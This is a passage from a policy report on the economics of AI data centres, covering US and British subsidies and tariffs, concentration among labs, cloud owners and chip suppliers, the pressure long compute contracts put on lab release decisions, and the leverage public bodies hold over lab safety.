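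Virginia kept its exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kWh on the electricity data centres use, from July 2026 to June 2028. According to Wingfield, the tax also covers power a site generates for itself. A one-gigawatt site would owe about $87 million a year. The state can collect at most $600 million a year across all sites, less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. Lawmakers also ordered a study of the exemption, due by 15 December 2026.

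### The case for national support

AI labs argue that the United States gains from building faster, because it would otherwise lose its lead over China. In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW of new power capacity by 2028. It asked for sites on federal land as well as quicker permits and grid connections.

If the argument is right, it supports measures that add to national capacity. A state tax break that moves a campus from Tennessee to Georgia adds none, but faster permits and new power lines could. Paying companies to buy chips would probably add much less while chips are scarce, because they would bid against each other for the same supply and much of the money would go to Nvidia. Several Chinese provinces have discounted electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips, although China is short of chips, not power.

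In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. If the credit covered everything in a $38 billion site, it would be worth $13.3 billion, about seven times the sales-tax exemption in the example. Data centres in every state would get it, so it could increase the total built where finance is the main constraint. But much of the money would go to sites companies would have built anyway.

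### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's data centres. She said this "backstop" would lower the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI borrow more against its chips. Lenders are cautious about lending against chips, which lose value quickly. A guarantee would have moved part of that risk to taxpayers, while OpenAI's shareholders would have kept the profits if the investment succeeded.

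Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

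The October request somewhat weakens that denial, because it was for tax credits for data centres and for grants, loans or guarantees for the manufacturers that supply them. A tax credit differs from a guarantee because the government pays it whether the project succeeds or fails. But both shift some of the cost to taxpayers, and the lab also benefits if subsidies make its suppliers' equipment cheaper.

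The government kept lending to the industry's suppliers. Less than two weeks after Sacks's statement, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation to restart the Three Mile Island reactor whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. The loan helps Microsoft indirectly by lowering the cost of supplying it. If Constellation repays the loan, taxpayers lose little, and the region gains a power plant that wasn't running.

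### Import duties and their exemptions

Washington has also raised some of the costs it is trying to reduce. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% import duty on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those meant for data centres in the United States. Without the exemption, the duty on $20 billion of these chips would be $5 billion, far more than any state would charge in sales tax. Trump's broader 2025 duties, imposed under emergency powers, also largely exempted chips and servers. The Supreme Court struck down those broader duties in February 2026.

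The chip exemption isn't clearly a subsidy by the definition above, because the duty covers few products and other American users, such as start-ups, are exempt too. If the government put a duty on all imported chips and exempted only data centres, it would favour them over carmakers and other buyers.

Data centres have had less protection from tariffs on metals, which Trump raised to 50% on steel, aluminium and copper products in 2025. The tariffs raise the price of building frames, cables and transformers. Utilities pay them too, and can pass the cost on to households.

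### Britain's location discounts

In Britain, businesses generally reclaim the value-added tax they pay on equipment, so a data centre there needs no special exemption for its servers. The government's main subsidy is a planned discount on electricity in some AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps large data centres get planning permission and grid connections. From April 2027, the discount would be up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England. A 500 MW site in Scotland could save about £95 million a year.

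The discounts are meant to change where companies build. Scotland often has more wind power than the lines to the south can carry, and the grid operator then pays wind farms to switch off and gas plants near the cities to run instead. A data centre in Scotland can use some of that wasted power, whereas one near London adds to the strain on the grid. If building in Scotland saves more than the discount is worth, other customers gain even if the site would have opened somewhere in Britain anyway. But most American sales-tax exemptions offer the same tax break wherever in the state a company builds, even where the grid is already full.

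## Who can afford to build

The terms of many of the arrangements described so far are easier for rich companies to meet. AEP Ohio waives its collateral requirement for customers with strong credit and plenty of cash, and Texas exempts a data centre from sales tax only if it involves an investment of at least $200 million. If rules like these stop smaller companies from building, fewer companies will control frontier AI.

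### Labs, owners and suppliers

Frontier AI can be concentrated among the labs that train models, the companies that own the chips, or the manufacturers that supply them. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four companies with equal shares score 2,500. Since 2023, American competition agencies have treated a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

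For labs, the best available measure is probably the computing capacity they use. The table gives median estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | Computing used | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | Cloud companies |
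| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | Cloud companies |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | SpaceXAI |

These shares give an index of about 2,200, roughly what four or five labs with equal shares would produce. Counting labs outside the top five would lower the index.

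Measures based on sales or usage vary more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the concentration index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper calls the latest figure moderately concentrated, but it is above the current threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gets only 1,150 from traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Chinese models account for about two thirds of that traffic, and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, so the figure probably understates concentration.

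Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, could still be as low as 1,150 for owners because several large companies share the remaining capacity.

Suppliers are far more concentrated. According to Akimitsu, one company sells about 86% of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins those chips to their memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business relationships instead of sales, also finds that hardware is the most concentrated part of the industry.

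Electricity rules affect mainly the owners, because they or their landlords sign for the power.

### What collateral costs a small developer

The argument that infrastructure rules favour the largest companies has three premises. Collateral, long contracts and private power plants require a strong balance sheet. Companies without one can't get large sites. And a lab without large sites can't stay at the frontier.

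Consider a developer that wants 100 MW from AEP Ohio. At the demand charge assumed earlier, its collateral would be about $80 million. What that costs depends on who is asking:

| Developer | Cost per year | Cost over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Rated at least A- and A3, with more than $800 million in cash | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pays a bank 1.5% a year for a guarantee | $1.2 million | $7 million |
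| Sets aside cash on which investors expect 15% a year | $12 million | $72 million |

Rich companies clearly have an advantage, but even $72 million would add less than 2% to the cost of a 100 MW site, which is about $3.8 billion with its chips. pv magazine USA's *Utilities can manage data center demand with focused tariffs and rate design* (2025) cites an estimate that the tariff could add nearly $10 million to such a developer's first-year costs, also a small amount compared with the cost of the site.

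Timing is a bigger problem than the amount. In a letter to applicants, AEP Ohio (2025) said it couldn't serve any of the 13 GW they had requested until a new high-voltage line opened, probably in late 2031. About a third of that demand would have to wait until around 2033. Applicants who signed had 30 days to post collateral or prove they were exempt. A developer therefore has to pledge its money nearly six years before it can expect any rent from the site.

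An independent data-centre company may have to pay to reserve power before it has a tenant. Bill Thomson of DC Blox, one such company, told Huq (2025) that large tenants won't negotiate without a guaranteed date for power, while utilities won't guarantee a date without signed contracts. DC Blox paused a project in South Carolina because of the upfront costs. Kelly Morgan, an analyst at S&P Global, said that reserving and paying for 280 MW in advance was almost normal for Microsoft or Amazon but "pretty much undoable" for most smaller providers.

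E3's *Balancing Risk and Growth* (2025) recommends raising collateral in stages and accepting guarantees from tenants or parent companies. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the paper, and its members would benefit from easier terms. But staged collateral would help small developers most, and it need not put ratepayers at risk if each payment arrives before the utility spends the money. AEP Ohio already lets a developer use the credit rating and cash of a financial sponsor that co-signs the contract.

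Long contracts are harder for a young company. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a twelve-year electricity contract would last more than twice as long as the company has existed.

Applying early for power can matter as much as having money. Customers who signed with AEP Ohio before its tariff took effect kept the old terms and their places ahead of later applicants. In Georgia, the state's new rules for large customers did not apply to DC Blox's existing contracts.

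### Borrowing someone else's credit

Companies without a strong balance sheet can still get large sites, usually by relying on a tenant's promise to pay rent. The joint venture at Abilene borrowed more than $9 billion this way. Applied Digital, a former bitcoin-mining company, had a 180 MW site in North Dakota and approval from the regional grid operator to expand it to 530 MW. The site needed no new power plants, because nearby wind farms were producing electricity that the grid couldn't carry away. In 2025 the asset manager Macquarie agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Applied Digital's data centres.

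A shortage of power can therefore help a small company that already has a grid connection, since richer companies will pay to use it. But lenders care who the tenant is. Both Applied Digital and DC Blox told Huq that hyperscalers' credit makes financing easier, and Thomson thought that small AI start-ups might be unable to provide the same assurance. Specialised developers thus widen the range of companies that build data centres more than the range that can rent them.

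Small sites avoid the problem because AEP Ohio's tariff doesn't cover data centres under 25 MW. At the 2025 average for OpenAI's sites, 25 MW would power the equivalent of about 23,000 H100 chips. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so an exempt site could have supported a frontier training run then, but it is far too small for one now. Developers can't avoid the tariff by splitting a large site into small ones, because the utility counts neighbouring buildings together. RMI, a clean-energy research group, finds that such clauses are common and that newer tariffs more often set a higher threshold, exempting larger sites.

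### Published tariffs and private deals

A published tariff protects small developers because they can read the price and terms before they apply, and any customer that meets the conditions gets them. In a private deal, the utility and one customer negotiate terms and ask regulators to approve them.

Large companies have more to offer in those negotiations. In 2025, EPRI reported that Google and Indiana Michigan Power had filed a custom contract for demand response, in which a customer reduces its use when power is short. Google can then move some of its computing to other sites, but a company with one building can't. Meta was able to support three new gas plants in Louisiana by promising to cover the revenue Entergy needed from them. A utility has little reason to design contracts like these for a 50 MW customer.

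Private deals don't necessarily harm anyone else. Google's flexibility frees capacity for other customers, and a regulator can reject a discount that shifts costs to households. But private deals harm competition when a utility promises limited capacity before smaller companies can apply. Publishing the contracts' main terms, and offering them to any customer that can meet them, would reduce that harm.

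The largest companies haven't generally campaigned for strict tariffs to keep rivals out. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed AEP Ohio's tariff, which is good evidence that they didn't expect to gain from it overall. But a tariff can cost Amazon money and still hurt a smaller competitor more.

### Labs that own almost nothing

OpenAI and Anthropic show that a frontier lab doesn't need to own large sites. Their cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) judged in May that OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of Google DeepMind at writing software with AI agents. Microsoft and Amazon also own huge numbers of chips, but their own labs appear much less advanced than those of Google and Meta (Epoch AI's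 *AI Chip Owners*).

Labs need a great deal of computing, however they get it, though the Chinese lab DeepSeek is a partial exception. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, it went from nothing to 13% of the market for language-model services in 18 months without being among the largest users of computing. This suggests that a lab can win customers with less computing, but because DeepSeek competes partly on price, its success is weaker evidence that a lab can train the most capable models with less.

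A lab that rents computing power depends on the companies it rents from. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and also from CoreWeave and SpaceX. Google and SpaceXAI train models that compete with Anthropic's. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue.

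Renting from several cloud companies gives a lab some protection if one raises its prices or ends a contract, but less when they are all short of capacity. Both labs have considered owning more of their computing. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, though it would still need data centre space and power to run them.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have mostly examined the cloud market in general. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs could make it harder for labs to switch providers and for other developers to get computing power. Later that year, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ended a long investigation and found that competition in cloud services "is not working well" (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding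 cloud market investigation*). By October 2026, Amazon and Microsoft had cut the fees they charge customers for leaving, but the authority said they had to do more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*).

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission made Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure the first cloud services subject to the Digital Markets Act, a law that sets extra rules for powerful technology companies (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). It found that proprietary features make it difficult for customers to leave (Data Governance Signal, *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*). The companies have six months to comply with rules that include letting customers move their data more easily. If they don't, the Commission could fine them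 up to 10% of their worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission is still investigating how well the law suits cloud services.

Easier switching should help a business that stores its records with Amazon. It helps a lab that uses a gigawatt less, because the lab can't leave unless another company has that much capacity free.

### Concentration without a power shortage

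Most of this concentration would probably exist even if power were plentiful. The five largest owners already had 63% of AI computing in early 2024, before states approved most of their large-load tariffs. These companies' share has since risen by eight percentage points, but electricity doesn't account for all of that rise, because they were also spending more on chips. Some regions were short of power before 2024, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

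Buildings and chips for a gigawatt site cost about $38 billion, and a private gas plant of the kind described earlier would add about $4 billion. Few companies could raise $38 billion but not $42 billion, which also suggests that electricity does little to limit who can build. Electricity has even less to do with the concentration among suppliers, which comes from the difficulty of making advanced chips.

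*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which more computing leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund more computing. Customers can also supply data that improves the next model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If that share grew by a third each year, it would double in about two and a half years.

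Rules on power probably have more effect on which of the smaller cloud companies and developers survive. If those companies disappeared, labs would have fewer places to rent data centre capacity.

### Who gains and who loses

| Arrangement | Hyperscaler | Lab that leases | Specialised developer | University or start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tariff with collateral | Higher costs, but often no collateral | Slightly higher rent | Hard to meet before a tenant signs | Little direct effect |
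| Private deal with a utility | Helps most | Helps if its landlord has one | Hard to get without a large tenant | Out of reach |
| Private power plant | Saves time | Saves time if its landlord builds one | Possible if a tenant's rent supports the loan | Out of reach |
| Exemption for small sites | Little use | Little use | Useful for small projects | Useful if it builds its own site |

Unlike other hyperscalers, Oracle had to post collateral in Wisconsin because of its weak credit rating. Rules that prioritise customers who bring their own power supply help hyperscalers for the same reason private plants do.

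Universities and start-ups feel the shortage mainly through the price of renting chips. By May 2026, hourly prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Cloud companies give some researchers free credits, but Marciniak warns that relying on them can steer research towards topics that suit the provider.

A federal order of January 2025 told the Defense and Energy departments to award at least one site on federal land to a group of small or medium-sized organisations, if a suitable group applied. Companies that built on federal land would also have had to plan to offer spare computing capacity to start-ups on non-discriminatory terms (Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025)). President Trump revoked the order that July, so nobody learned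 whether small organisations could finance such a site together.

### Are fewer labs safer?

Researchers disagree about what concentration means for safety. A regulator can inspect five labs more easily than fifty, and it could trace most of the world's AI computing through the records of five owners. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Akimitsu summarises, argue that governments can regulate AI through computing partly because so few companies supply it. Labs with fewer competitors may also feel less pressure to release a model before they finish testing it.

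But a government may be reluctant to punish a company it depends on. Akimitsu also cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives companies the means and the motive to gain political power. In the Southaven lawsuit, the federal government sided with xAI on national security grounds.

Companies that own their data centres may be harder for regulators to discipline than labs that rent. If a regulator stopped OpenAI from training a model, Microsoft and Oracle could in time rent the same chips to another lab. If the regulator shut down Microsoft's data centres, thousands of unrelated businesses would also lose their computing. A regulator's threat to stop a lab also becomes less believable as the number of labs falls, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

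Concentration can weaken supervision as well as discipline. Marciniak points out that researchers without much computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge a lab's claims about its models. A regulator watching only five labs would then have to rely heavily on what they tell it, unless it paid for enough computing power to run its own tests.

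## Long contracts and the pressure to keep growing

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the twelve months to September 2027, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is slightly more than it would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. It would still owe the money if it held back a new model for safety reasons. Long contracts may therefore give labs a reason to release models too early.

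### How a future choice becomes a fixed bill

A take-or-pay contract for computing requires the buyer to pay for the capacity it reserves whether or not it uses it, like a minimum demand charge for electricity. Suppose a lab can rent a block of chips for $1.3 billion a year with no commitment, or for $1 billion a year if it signs for five years. The contract is cheaper if the lab expects to use at least 77% of the capacity. Once it signs, it owes $5 billion no matter how much it uses. Running one more job on the chips then adds almost nothing to its costs, so the lab has good reason to keep them busy.

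Fixed power bills are much smaller. The $144 million minimum charge in the earlier example is less than 2% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site.

Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion in future purchases. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

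### What the companies have promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion. It expects half of that to fall due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

OpenAI, which is still private, publishes no comparable figure. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Contracts announced or reported that autumn included $250 billion for Microsoft and $300 billion for Oracle. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The shorter period explains part of the difference, but some of the $1.4 trillion may never have been a firm obligation.

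OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in, and investors have to supply the difference. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock market listing until 2027.

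The companies that labs rent from have made even larger promises. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Future leases account for $1.3 trillion and other orders for $1.9 trillion. Each company reports these figures differently, and some of the money is not for data centres.

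### Who loses if a lab stops paying

If OpenAI stopped paying for Abilene, Oracle would lose money first, because it would still owe rent under its 15-year lease. The landlord and its banks would lose money only if Oracle failed too and they couldn't find another tenant at the same rent. A utility would draw on the collateral it held, and its other customers could have to pay whatever that didn't cover. Taxpayers could lose money if the government rescued the lab, which the White House ruled out in 2025.

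Lenders often protect themselves by getting a richer company to back the debt. Meta has agreed to lease its Hyperion campus for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20. The Chinese news site ifeng, citing an analysis by The Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it doesn't stay for the full 20 years. Meta doesn't record this promise as a liability because it considers a payment unlikely.

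Some suppliers also invest in the labs that buy from them. Amazon sells computing to Anthropic and bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a large customer and much of its investment at the same time.

In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

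### The cost of a three-month delay

Long contracts could make labs less careful about releasing models. A lab must make its payments whether or not it releases a model, so a delay costs it cash. The people who decide on a release know this, and they may accept weaker tests or safeguards than they would if waiting cost nothing.

The second step needs a correction. The delay costs the lab the revenue that the new model would have brought in, not the computing bill, which the lab owes either way. The contract makes this loss worse because the lab can't offset it by renting fewer chips.

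Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the size. The example assumes that:

- A quarter of the $70.7 billion, or $17.7 billion, falls due during the delay.
- Existing models go on earning $17 billion a quarter, and the new model would have added $5.4 billion, as much as revenue grew between the second and third quarters of 2026.
- Without the new model, a quarter of the computing capacity is idle. The lab sublets half of that at the price it pays, which brings in $2.2 billion.

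| | Release on time | Three-month delay, customers stay | Three-month delay, a fifth of existing revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from models | $22.4 billion | $17.0 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Income from subletting | – | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Computing bill | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Left for everything else | $4.7 billion | $1.5 billion | –$1.9 billion |
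| Cost of the delay | – | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion |

If the lab couldn't sublet anything, the delay would cost $5.4 billion or $8.8 billion. If it could instead hand back the idle capacity and stop paying for it, a delay in which customers stayed would still cost $1 billion. The take-or-pay terms therefore account for $2.2 billion of that delay's $3.2 billion cost.

Anthropic could afford a delay like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so the delay would use 2% to 5% of it. A delay would be harder for OpenAI, which needs new money from investors even when it releases models on time.

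### How well the argument holds up

Anthropic has some flexibility in how much it pays and when. About $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on conditions or include a right to terminate, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that it pays only as they deliver it. A late data centre would therefore delay some of the payments. According to EconoTimes, Amodei has also said that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, which should leave some room for a delay.

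A delayed release might also leave fewer chips idle than the example assumes. In the third quarter, Anthropic took a $5 billion charge for short-term computing, which turned a profit into an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company buying extra capacity at short notice could probably use some of the spare chips to serve its existing models, or rent less short-term capacity. Subletting is also easy while chips are scarce, but it would be harder in a slump, when other labs would be trying to sublet too.

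The last step in the argument, that financial commitments affect what labs decide, has the least support. There is no public evidence that these commitments have changed a lab's decision about a release or a safety measure. But labs discuss such decisions in private, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that this has never happened.

The closest case is Anthropic's promise to pause training. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with safety goals on which it grades itself. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason.

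Competition is enough to explain the change. The 2023 policy already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them, and the company was then worth about $4 billion and can't have owed anything like today's sums. Fixed bills could still have played a part, since losing customers to a rival is more dangerous for a company with large debts.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from shareholders who want faster releases. Its directors must weigh profit against the public benefit, and its founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). But cloud companies can demand payment without holding any votes. Labs that own their chips also face pressure to grow, because idle chips lose value every month.

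### Safety failures and spare capacity

A lab can also lose revenue by releasing a dangerous model. Customers who can leave without notice may do so after a serious failure, and the lab's computing bill would stay the same. Suppose a failure would cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue for a year, or $13.6 billion. A delay costing $3.2 billion would then pay for itself only if it made that failure at least 24 percentage points less likely. If the failure cost a whole year's revenue, making it about 5 points less likely would be enough.

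A lab acting in its own interest therefore has reason to be careful about failures that are likely or would ruin it, but much less reason to be careful about unlikely ones that mainly hurt other people. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of lost revenue can't fully reflect a risk of that size.

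A lab could also use the idle capacity during the delay to run safety tests and research on chips it has already paid for, giving up at most the $2.2 billion it could have earned by subletting them. If it also paused the training of more capable models, it would free far more capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers, according to Kahn.

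But the same chips could train the next model. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Without a firm rule on how the spare capacity is used, delaying a release could lead to a more capable model a few months later.

### What an agreed limit would cost

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tracking progress with perplexity,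 a measure of how well a model predicts text.

If every lab stopped at the same limit, none would lose customers to a more capable rival. But they could all have spare chips at once, so subletting would bring in little. In the example, a quarter's delay would then cost $5.4 billion, compared with $6.6 billion for a lab that waited alone and lost a fifth of its revenue. The cost would be lower if businesses kept finding new uses for existing models, because revenue could grow without new models.

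A limit that held for years would be much more expensive. Anthropic expects its commitments to average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At its latest quarterly rate, it would earn $68 billion a year, leaving a gap of about $49 billion. Its present cash would cover that gap for less than three years, not counting staff pay. OpenAI would need about $44 billion a year from investors if its revenue and costs stayed at their third-quarter level, and its costs will probably rise as suppliers deliver what it has ordered. Both companies would probably have to renegotiate their contracts long before the money ran out, and their cloud companies and landlords would bear part of the cost.

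These contracts give labs a reason to prefer limits loose enough for revenue to keep growing, so the choice of measure matters too. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If a lab could make its models more capable without improving their perplexity, a limit on perplexity would cost it little revenue and do little for safety.

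Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A lab that promises to wait could make the promise more believable by negotiating the right to postpone deliveries of computing capacity while a limit is in force. Suppliers would charge for that right, because they would still have to pay their own lenders during the delay.

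## What hold the public has over a lab

A lab's computing contracts are of little use until the data centres have land, permits and power, much of which public bodies control. This gives those bodies public leverage, meaning they can change a company's conduct by granting, refusing or attaching conditions to something it needs. Governments already use this leverage to make data centres pay for substations and limit their noise. To use it for safety, they would have to change how a lab handles its models, for example by requiring it to test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft or delay a release until safeguards are ready.

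### Five tests of leverage

A public body has leverage over safety only if it passes five tests:

1. It controls something the lab needs.
2. The lab has no easy substitute.
3. The law allows the body to ask about safety.
4. Its condition binds the lab, and not only the lab's landlord or cloud provider.
5. Someone can check compliance and enforce the condition after the data centre opens.

The second test limits how much a condition can cost, because a lab will accept it only if using its next-best site would cost more. On Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, opening a year late cuts the value of a 100 MW site by $543 million, or about $5.4 billion for a gigawatt. If the next-best site would open a year later, a lab planning a gigawatt site should accept conditions costing up to about $5.4 billion. If a neighbouring state can supply the power just as soon, the lab has little reason to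 accept any conditions.

A programme of outside safety tests costing tens of millions of dollars would be far below that limit. But in the earlier example based on Anthropic's accounts, holding back a new model for three months cost $3.2 billion to $6.6 billion, because the delay affected the whole business. A public body that controls one site could probably get a lab to accept tests, but not to hold back its models for long.

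### How five public bodies compare

| Public body | Does the lab need what it controls? | Substitute | Authority over safety | Reaches the lab? | Enforceable later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State commission approving a tariff | Yes, for grid power | Another state or a private plant | Very little | Only if the lab is the utility's customer | Yes, for payments |
| Grid operator granting a connection | Yes, for grid power | Another region or a private plant | Only over the grid's reliability | Only if the lab is the applicant | Yes, for power use |
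| County deciding on zoning | Yes | Another county | Little beyond local effects | Mostly binds the site's owner | Yes, for local effects |
| State granting a tax exemption | No, but it saves money | Another state | Broad, if lawmakers write it in | Only if the terms cover tenants | Yes, by audit and repayment |
| Federal agency leasing land | No, but it can save time | Private land | Broad, if Congress allows it | Only if the lease covers tenants | Yes, by inspection or ending the lease |

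State commissions have strong powers, but over a narrow subject. Glosser's *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (2026) counted 27 states with pending bills on large customers, and the questions it lists are about who pays for new plants and lines. Outsiders can't always check even the payment terms, because utilities ask commissions to keep their contracts with data centres confidential, according to Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025).

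Grid operators have even less freedom. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reports that FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut off some new data centres first in a shortage, noting that federal law leaves retail electricity sales to the states. If PJM can't impose those power cuts to protect the grid, it is very unlikely to have authority over how a customer trains its models.

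Texas has gone furthest in using grid access for other purposes. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect and said that noncompliant projects should be denied access to the grid, according to the lawyers Thornton and Warner (2026). The law firm Linklaters lists the subjects of the audit, which include tax incentives, water, on-site generation and ownership, but not AI safety. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking more than 1,800 projects with a combined demand of over 474 GW. A state that oversees its own grid can therefore make a very large number of developers answer questions well beyond electricity.

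A county can often refuse a data centre, unless its zoning code already allows one on that land. It can also set conditions on noise, water and traffic. A developer could more easily challenge a condition about AI models, because zoning deals with the effects of land use. If a county requires a developer to give up land or money in exchange for a permit, the US Supreme Court requires the demand to be related to the development's effects and roughly proportional to them.

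State lawmakers can set a wide range of conditions on a tax exemption. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends that states grant tax breaks openly and only with proof that the data centres bring a net economic benefit. A state could also require proof of safety tests, and reclaim the money if a lab stopped testing. This leverage would last, because the owner uses the exemption again each time it replaces its chips. But opening a few months sooner elsewhere is worth more to the owner than the exemption, and states that repeal their exemptions lose this leverage.

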